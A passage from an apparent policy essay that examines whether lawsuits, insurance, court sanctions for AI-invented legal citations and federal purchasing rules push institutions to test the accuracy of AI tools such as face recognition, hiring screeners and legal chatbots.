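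Job applicants have got further in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants, and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in California in 2023. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

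A liability rule in American employment law also encourages employers to validate their hiring tests. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer whose hiring test screens out a disproportionate share of one race has had to show that the test is related to the job. Federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to show this with a validation study, which can compare people's test scores with how well they later do the work. An employer without a study can't use its ignorance as an excuse, though a police department often can.

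But employers need that defence only after a plaintiff has shown the disparity, and rejected applicants rarely see other applicants' scores. The rule for age discrimination is also looser, since the employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves private plaintiffs like Mobley to bring most of them.

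A lawsuit over an algorithm doesn't necessarily test its accuracy. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in Minnesota in 2023, patients and families say that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors had recommended. They allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten denials that patients appealed were reversed. That reversal rate isn't a validated error rate, because they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients may well have the strongest cases. UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't make coverage decisions.

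In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue breach of contract, because the insurer's documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. That claim depends on who made the decisions, not on how often the program was wrong, so an insurer could avoid a similar suit by having a doctor approve each denial or by rewording its documents.

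### Whose money pays the victim

Police officers who are sued almost never pay plaintiffs themselves. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz collected records from 44 large police agencies and 37 smaller ones for 2006 to 2011. Plaintiffs who sued the large agencies' officers received about $730 million, of which the officers personally paid 0.02%. In the smaller agencies, no officer paid anything. Employers paid the rest, sometimes even where local rules forbade indemnification. So a plaintiff who can't meet the *Monell* standard can often still collect from the city by suing the officer, but the city then pays without a court having examined its policies.

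In *How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz studied which part of the government pays for lawsuits in 100 jurisdictions and found that about half of the police agencies contributed something from their own budgets. Contributing affected them less than one would expect. Some big departments paid millions a year with little effect, because the city had budgeted for it or made up the difference. Some small departments paid nothing but could lose their insurance after one bad case and have to shut down.

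These findings apply directly to face recognition, because the same budgets pay for false-match suits. They describe the share of the bill that departments pay, which is used in the deterrence formula. They don't show how that share affects behaviour, since Schwartz didn't compare misconduct between departments that pay and those that don't.

A department could also learn from a suit that costs it nothing. Schwartz found in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) that police leaders often knew little about the suits against their officers, because city lawyers handled them and nobody passed on the details. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she studied a handful of departments, chosen because they were unusual in reviewing their suits. These departments found allegations that hadn't appeared in complaints or officers' reports, and sometimes patterns that they could fix with better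 training. Face-match suits ought to be easier to learn from than most, because the same software and the same few steps produce the errors.

### Does malpractice liability make doctors careful?

Medicine has the largest body of research on whether lawsuits improve professional work, and the results are discouraging. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one.

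Most of those studies compare places where suing is a bit easier with places where it is a bit harder. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a sharper contrast in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). American soldiers on active duty can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their relatives treated in the same hospitals can. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from suits cut spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits made doctors provide more care, but the extra care didn't seem to help.

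*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, provides contrary evidence. They found that preventable hospital injuries rose in five states that limited malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, compared with other states. These injuries are more closely tied to carelessness than deaths are, so the study may have detected an effect that others missed.

As with face searches, malpractice law is a weaker deterrent because few victims sue. In a study of patients hospitalized in New York in 1984, fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed a claim. Patients harmed by an AI tool are probably even less likely to sue, since they can't see that an alarm should have gone off. Insurance also shields doctors from most of the cost, and premiums usually depend more on specialty and location than on a doctor's own record.

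The evidence applies less well to the decision to validate a tool. A surgeon can do little about a lawsuit except try harder, which she presumably does already, whereas hospital managers who haven't tested a sepsis alarm can obviously test it. Anaesthesia is a better comparison. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists faced very high premiums and began to study insurers' files of old claims. They found that many deaths came from breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time, and adopted standards for monitoring patients. Deaths and premiums fell. Better monitoring equipment was arriving anyway, but the lawsuits also helped, partly because the claims were studied as a group.

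### What Detroit did

Detroit is the best available test of whether a lawsuit changes how police use an AI tool, because its police department publishes counts of its searches. The department bought face-recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 the city's police board approved a policy that already said a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest.

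Police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. All three were innocent, and in each case a witness had picked the software's candidate from a photo lineup. Oliver's and Williams's suits had been public for years and were still pending when police arrested Woodruff, so neither the suits nor a written policy prevented a third such arrest.

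The city settled with Robert Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out what the police agreed to:

- They may not hold a lineup based only on a face match, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup. A detective has to document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.
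- Lineup witnesses see one photo at a time, and never the photo that the software matched. Nobody may tell them about the match, and they have to say how confident they are.
- Analysts record the quality of the image they searched with, and how many other photos of the candidate were in the database but didn't come up. Prosecutors get these forms whenever police used a search and somebody is charged.
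- The department trains all its officers on the rules and audits every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Its terms are strict, but they don't require Detroit to measure how often its searches lead to the wrong person. The closest requirement is to record when the software misses other photos of the person it matched. If the database holds five photos of a man and the software lists only one, the match looks doubtful. This record helps check a single search, but the terms don't require anyone to total the results across searches.

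BridgeDetroit, a local news site, and the department's own reports give the number of searches:

| Period | Searches | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| January 1 to June 25, 2023 | 69 | 30 |
| All of 2023 | about 100 | |
| 2024 | 28 | |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| January 1 to February 15, 2026 | 0 | |

The department told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules led to the drop, and the ACLU agrees. But a year before the settlement, searches had already fallen by more than half. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) counted 69 searches by late June, which leaves only about 30 for the rest of that year.

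Woodruff sued in August 2023, newspapers across the country covered her case, and the police chief announced tighter rules within days. In March 2024, three months before the settlement, the department told the police board in its presentation *Facial Recognition* (2024) that it already required corroborating evidence, approval from two commanders and lineups shown one photo at a time. The settlement made similar rules enforceable and added to them. This timing is better evidence for the combined effect of lawsuits and bad publicity than for the effect of the settlement terms. Violent crime in Detroit also fell, but by far less than 91%, and there is no similar city without a lawsuit to compare it with.

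It is harder to say whether the safeguards make each search safer. The ACLU of Georgia's list of known wrongful arrests contains none by Detroit police after Woodruff's, but the police also ran only 37 searches in 2024 and 2025. They used to run about 125 a year, according to a newspaper report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Detroit Police Department faces lawsuits over its use of facial recognition technology*. Three known wrongful arrests in about six years is therefore about one per 250 searches, and at that rate 37 searches would have produced about 0.15 wrongful arrests even without the new safeguards.

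The department says it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It has finished the audit of old cases, but a spokesperson couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. The department's count of policy violations isn't much help either, because the June 2023 report recorded no searches that violated policy that year, a period that includes the search behind Woodruff's arrest. Either the police followed their policy and it didn't protect her, or the count leaves out failures that matter.

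Detroit thus came closer to giving up the tool than to validating it. After spending about $2.4 million on face recognition, the city has spent nothing on it since 2022 and now relies on a system run by the Michigan State Police. It has no contract to reconsider and no software of its own to test. Other police forces in Michigan can use the same state system without being bound by Detroit's settlement. It is unknown what Detroit's detectives do in place of the searches, or how often that leads to a wrongful arrest.

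### Insurers that set conditions

An insurer that pays for police misconduct has a reason to prevent it, and can see patterns across hundreds of departments. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, studied these insurers in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017). He read policies and other industry documents and interviewed more than thirty people, including insurance staff, lawyers and consultants. He found that most American police agencies have liability insurance, either from a company or from a pool that local governments run together.

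Some of these insurers review a police department's written policies, inspect the department, pay for training, or charge more after bad years. A few withdraw cover, which can put more pressure on a police chief than most other remedies in this field. Maywood, California, disbanded its police force after its insurance pool withdrew cover in 2010.

Rappaport shows what insurers can do and sometimes do, but not how much misconduct they prevent. Insurers also have reason to describe their advice as effective. The largest cities mostly insure themselves, so pressure from insurers falls mainly on small and medium-sized departments. This is useful in the case of untested software, because small departments have the least reason to pay for a test, and an insurer could commission one for all its customers.

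But insurers respond to losses, and so far there have been few. Dillon's lawyers counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests from false face matches nationwide. An insurer that covers hundreds of departments may never have paid a claim for one, and it has much more reason to worry about car chases and shootings.

### Insurance for AI losses

Insurers of ordinary businesses have started to worry about AI, and some now refuse to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American industry, introduced optional general liability exclusions for losses from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

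An insurance exclusion for AI makes the institution bear its own losses, which should give it more reason to test its tools. But the exclusion applies equally to tested and untested tools, so testing doesn't restore coverage. An uninsured institution may be unable to compensate everyone it harms. A small clinic that goes bankrupt after one judgment won't pay the others. The Verisk wording is also limited to generative AI, so it would apply to a chatbot that defames somebody but probably not to a face search or a sepsis score.

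Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and this cover does depend on testing. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance that pays if an AI system performs worse than its seller promised. Munich Re examines the system and its test results before setting a price. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling similar cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla assessed it but only 85% later, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. These policies require a measured error rate because the insurer has to know what normal performance is.

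The insurer also has more reason than the seller to measure a tool's accuracy honestly, because it loses money if it overstates that accuracy. But it only has reason to count errors that cost its customer money, which leaves out people who are wrongly put on a candidate list and never find out. If the seller buys the policy, the insurer's test may also not match the conditions in which any particular buyer uses the tool.

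## Penalties for lawyers who file AI-invented citations

An invented court decision in a legal brief is easy to catch, unlike a false face match, because the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look it up. The lawyer who wrote the brief has also signed it, and the judge can penalize that lawyer directly. Penalties on the user of an unreliable tool should therefore work better here than in other settings.

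### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, his lawyers' reply cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

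In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, which covers what a lawyer certifies by signing a filing. The rule limits a penalty to what "suffices to deter repetition" by that lawyer or others in a similar position, so deterrence is its stated purpose. It also holds a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Castel found that they weren't.

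The story was reported worldwide. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had been naive to hope the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say he hadn't known that chatbots invent cases. By 2026 a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 had written that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But lawyers can still misunderstand a particular tool. State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that eight filings had cited nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer responsible had believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Neither was true, and she could have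 found that out by looking up a few of the citations.

### What a caught lawyer pays

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026 and counted 587 American cases involving a lawyer. The database lists a sum to be paid in 158 of these cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116.

The largest sum was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up. A New York federal judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising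 before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

Other judges have been much more lenient. The State Farm lawyer was fined $999.99, one cent below the amount that California judges must report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. In a case described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, an appeals court majority responded to false quotations with a reminder to take care, despite a dissent in favor of sanctions.

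Much of the variation in penalties depends on how the lawyer responded after someone noticed the invented citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Reducing penalties for honesty makes sense, but it encourages lawyers to apologise quickly as well as to check their citations.

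The typical fine is also too small to explain why lawyers check their citations. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in twenty unchecked AI-drafted briefs contains a fake case, and that courts notice half of those. About a quarter of the lawyers in the database had to pay, typically $3,000, so the expected fine is about $19 per unchecked brief. An hour spent looking up citations costs far more. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from embarrassment, lost clients and the risk to a licence. Charlotin told AFP that a caught lawyer's credibility is "in tatters".

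### Did the penalties deter anyone?

The number of cases kept rising for three years after *Mata*. The table combines American totals from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) with Vaquill's counts of lawyers for the first two years.

| Year of decision | US cases | Cases involving lawyers | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
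| 2024 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 40% |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 256 | 38% |

Most of the other cases involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. Courts have seldom fined them. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 fines, though one exceeded $66,000. Lawyers' share of the cases has hardly changed as news of the sanctions has spread, whereas it should have fallen if the threat to their careers had a large effect. This is only modest evidence against deterrence, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than everyone else, which would hide an improvement in their habits.

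*The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% after it. Complaints that looked AI-written came disproportionately from first-time filers, who are unlikely to have heard about fines in other cases.

The number of new cases worldwide may now be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop from an average of 154 a month to 125. He had logged another 117 in the fourth quarter by then.

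Some of this decline probably reflects delays in adding cases to the database. It listed 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The figures in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI legal research, imply that by October 2026 it held 939 cases from before 2026. New cases were arriving at five or six a day that December, so the rest of the month accounts for about 80 of the 249 additional cases. Charlotin must have added the other roughly 170, nearly a fifth of the total, after the year ended. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 is short by the same proportion, the true count is about 460 and there was no decline. But cases from that quarter have had almost two months to be added, so the shortfall is probably smaller.

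Charlotin attributes most of the decline, if it is real, to better AI tools rather than to judges. Courts haven't become more consistent about punishment either. Langham describes a crackdown, but her figures show fines in 19% of the American cases from 2025 and 9% of those from the first seven months of 2026, while referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were presumably still waiting for a decision on sanctions.

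### More use, more errors or more detection

A rising count of AI-invented citations could mean that more people use AI, that the tools invent more citations per use, or that courts catch a larger share of them.

The use of AI to write complaints has certainly grown. Williams cites figures showing that software flagged about 1% of a sample of federal complaints as AI-written in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Stanford researchers estimated that in Santa Clara County, California, the AI-written share of complaints filed by lawyers rose roughly sevenfold, from about 5% in 2024 to a third in 2026, according to Brinsa's article on their work. American cases of AI-invented citations involving lawyers rose about 26-fold, from 14 in 2024 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

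The Santa Clara complaints don't establish that lawyers have become more careless. They come from one county, and a complaint, which opens a lawsuit, usually cites far fewer cases than later briefs. The estimates of AI use are also sensitive to detector settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that changing one detector's settings moved the share of the same complaints it flagged from 10% to 98%. The researchers corrected for this by calibrating their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database in which courts had already found invented material.

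*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented didn't fall consistently from one generation to the next, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did significantly worse than the best version from mid-2024. But models newer than GPT-5.1 are now in use, and they may explain the recent decline.

Better detection is the hardest factor to separate from a real increase in fake citations. eDiscovery Today argued that if people were just getting better at finding cases, they would also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair argument against the idea that Charlotin's searches improved, but it doesn't rule out that judges became more aware of the problem. Charlotin can only find a fake citation that a court wrote about, and a judge who had never heard of the problem in 2023 wouldn't have written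 about it.

Courts have also given lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer about $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't caught them, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. A ruling like this should raise the number of known cases even if the number of fake citations stays the same.

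To calculate the rate of invented citations, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted filings cite legal authority, with separate counts for lawyers and for people representing themselves. Nobody has these counts. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, divides about 955 known incidents by 40 million American court cases. The resulting rate of about one in 42,000 offers limited reassurance because most of those cases may have involved no AI, and many involve no legal argument.

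Cases involving American lawyers are on course to a little more than double between 2025 and 2026. That would mean lawyers became more careful per brief if the number of AI-assisted briefs tripled over the same period, but less careful if it grew by only half. To avoid relying on what judges happen to notice, researchers could draw briefs at random from each year, look up every citation and estimate how many of the briefs used AI. Looking up citations takes little work, so it is surprising that the best evidence is still a list of detected cases.

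### What firms, courts and insurers did

After *Mata*, courts began requiring people to disclose their use of AI or check its output. The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks court orders and rules on AI, and 224 entries in its tracker require disclosure, verification or both, while only six prohibit AI use. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for its whole region and decided against it. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and that Texas has proposed requiring everyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations are not fabricated. Like the New York rules that Williams studied, these measures require people to check each document but not to measure how often the tool fails.

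The American Bar Association told managing lawyers in 2024 to set clear policies on AI, and many firms have done so. Some malpractice insurers now ask about AI on their application forms, but there is little public evidence that the answers affect premiums. Malpractice policies usually exclude fines and sanctions, so a lawyer or firm can't pass these on as easily as a police officer can pass on damages.

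The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, recounted in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, shows what a policy can do for a firm. Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool he was piloting to help write a brief. He left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The brief contained invented quotations from real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

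The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The judge treated these safeguards as the exceptional circumstances that excuse a firm from joint responsibility. Rollo paid $2,500 himself. The court didn't require him to take an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

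Rollo's correction also shows that easy detection has limits. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that software can find a nonexistent case by searching a database, but has to examine the opinion itself to find a misquotation or a misstated holding. A lawyer who fears only the embarrassment of citing a fake case can run the database search and still file a brief with those other errors.

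### Judges who withdrew their own orders

Two federal judges withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion with invented quotations, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order with false statements about the case. After Senator Charles Grassley asked what had happened, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against his instructions, and Wingate said a clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

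Neither judge paid a fine. Neals put his ban on AI research in writing. Wingate required that a second clerk review every draft and that staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Publicity and a senator's letter thus led both judges to change their procedures within months, although the evidence for these changes comes from the judges' own letters.

Judges can also adopt citations that someone else invented. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on apparently fake citations. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes this as probably the first known ruling of its kind. In March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads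 Surge*. A New York bill introduced that November would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority.

### Punishing the lawyer or the firm

Personal penalties suit AI-invented citations because the lawyer who signs a filing can prevent the error by looking up each case first, even if she doesn't know how often the tool invents one. Fining a detective for relying on a wrong face match would do less good, because he can't look up whether the match is right. Even for lawyers, the record on fines is unimpressive.

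Even among lawyers, a personal penalty may not reach the person who set up the work. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two, sparing a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, repeatedly filed documents with AI errors in criminal cases. In August 2026 an appeals court appointed a judge to consider sanctions against the district attorney, who runs the office, according to CalMatters' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). The appeals court that suspended two lawyers in June also imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. These cases are too recent to show whether holding the organisation responsible works better.

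In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn found that most of the lawyers in the database worked in solo practices or small firms. A lawyer who works alone writes the policy, checks the brief and pays the fine, so for many of these lawyers there is hardly any distinction between penalising the lawyer and penalising the firm. Large firms make these mistakes too. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing full of AI errors, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

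*Leiske* sets a standard of care for larger firms that they can meet with a written policy and a training record. This gives firms good reason to adopt both, but no further reason to check whether they work. Before sparing a firm, a court could also require regular checks. For example, each quarter the firm could pick fifty of its AI-assisted briefs at random, have someone look up every citation, and record how many errors its reviewers had missed. With these checks, Richards, Layton & Finger would have known how often its policy failed before a judge discovered the problem.

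## Compliance with public purchasing rules

Police forces, hospitals and agencies buy many of their AI tools, and they can insist on tests before they sign a contract, while the seller still has a reason to agree. A court, by contrast, can order a law firm to check its AI-assisted work only after something has gone wrong.

### Contract terms that require a test

A purchaser can use six kinds of term, each of which changes who pays for the tool's errors.

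| Term | What it requires | Effect on the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on the buyer's own data | The tool processes past cases whose right answers the buyer knows | The seller loses the sale if the tool fails; the buyer pays to prepare the cases |
| Stated error limit | The tool stays below agreed error rates | The seller breaks the contract if its accuracy claim is false |
| Access for auditors | Outsiders can see logs, settings and test results | Moves no money itself, but makes it likelier that somebody finds the errors |
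| Duty to report failures | The seller tells all its customers about a fault | The seller bears the cost of bad news, and other buyers can act before they have a victim |
| Indemnity | The seller repays damages that the buyer owes | The cost of lawsuits moves from the buyer to the seller |
| Right to stop paying | The buyer can withhold payment if the tool fails | The seller loses income even if no victim sues |

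An error limit needs a test large enough to verify it. If a department runs 100 trial searches for people who aren't in the database and gets no false candidates, the true rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 such searches without an error. The limit also has to cover both missed matches and false ones at the threshold the police will use. Virginia's 98% standard doesn't cover both.

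An indemnity can discourage a police department from testing an AI tool, because the department saves nothing by testing if the seller repays all its damages. The seller then has a good reason to test and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it can't easily examine one department's cameras or staff. A sensible contract would therefore make the indemnity conditional on the department testing the tool locally.

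A buyer's right to stop paying for an AI tool doesn't depend on a victim finding out about the tool. But the seller will only fear losing payment if the buyer can manage without the tool, and Arkansas couldn't manage without its home-care algorithm.

### The two American memoranda

The United States has the most detailed public rules of this kind. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, governs how they buy it.

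Under M-25-21, OMB treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including face matching by law enforcement, medical diagnosis, benefit fraud detection and job applicant screening. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

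An agency must test a high-impact tool before deploying it, in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". This is close to validation, but the memorandum sets no maximum error rate. An agency that can't see the seller's code has to test from the outside, for example by querying the tool and recording the answers. It may also send test data to the seller and get the results back, but then the seller runs the test on its own product.

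The agency must also write an impact assessment, have somebody who didn't work on the tool review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. After deployment, it must monitor the tool, train the staff who use it, and let people appeal where appropriate. Agencies had 365 days to document these steps and must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply.

There are three ways out:

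- A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency should still follow the rules where practicable.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver needs a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a fresh certification every year.
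- The agency can decide that the use isn't high-impact after all.

Agencies are supposed to publish summaries of both waivers and decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact. But an official who wants to avoid a test will usually find it easier to reclassify the tool than to get a waiver. A waiver has to be renewed each year and requires the agency to admit that the tool falls short of a rule, whereas the rule doesn't apply to a reclassified tool.

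M-25-22 applies to tenders from about October 2025. Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance* describes it as covering the whole purchase, from identifying risks to closing out the contract, with directions on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on one seller. M-25-21 only encourages agencies, "where practicable", to test purchased tools in real-world conditions and to consider contract terms on monitoring. The firm duty to test therefore falls on the agency, which must negotiate for any help it needs from the seller.

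### What agencies did by the deadline

The rules cover a lot of software. Fifty-six agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A Brookings researcher told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that the increase reflects more AI, better reporting, and an unusually large jump at NASA. Most of the uses were still in development or being piloted.

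The deadline for high-impact tools was April 3, 2026. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done about it and compared the answers with the published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it did about high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
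| Labor | Listed one; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one, with monitoring plans unfinished and no completed independent review; said it had removed uses that fell short |
| State | Retired one that had been in a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one as not high-impact; its one deployed use didn't yet meet every requirement |
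| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products |
| General Services Administration | Ended none; its inventory didn't sort uses by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified none |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and didn't reply |

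Agencies did withdraw some tools. The inventories list five high-impact uses that Veterans Affairs and the State Department retired or moved back to development. Labor and NASA reported removing others but didn't name them. The State Department told the reporters it had decommissioned nothing, so its retired pilot may have ended for unrelated reasons. None of these agencies gave a measured error rate as the reason for dropping a tool.

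It is much harder to say how many tools met the requirements. Veterans Affairs has the best record on paper, but a completed field doesn't show that the tool did well on a test. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory showed two of them unfinished.

Few agencies used waivers. One was the Department of Energy, which waived a requirement for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The requirement didn't apply to the tool, because the department had classified it as not high-impact. Two agencies had reclassified three tools. These numbers are small, and some of the changes may be right (an office assistant like Copilot doesn't obviously decide anyone's rights), but they fit the expectation that agencies would rather reclassify a tool than ask for a waiver.

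### What inspectors found in the files

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, checked the records behind the AI inventories at two agencies. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of the five AI uses they examined at the IRS, the tax service, had documents describing how staff had tested it. IRS managers said that they had checked the data but hadn't made it a priority to write the checks down. Even if they did check it, nobody else can use an unrecorded check to find out how often a tool errs.

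The IRS also promised to finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. In April, it should have switched off any tool that lacked an assessment, unless it had waived the requirement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 65 of the 126 AI uses the IRS had in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, so outsiders can't follow most of this.

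The Small Business Administration told the public that it had no high-impact AI, but it had no process for identifying it. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which it didn't list in its AI inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers told the inspector general the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses supports him because it includes loans and fraud detection. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency had published no inventory for 2021 to 2024.

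### Homeland Security's face searches

The Department of Homeland Security is the most relevant agency to the police examples, because its immigration agents have been photographing people in the street and searching for their faces with an app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025. FedScoop reported that the department published its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late and over a year after agents started using the app.

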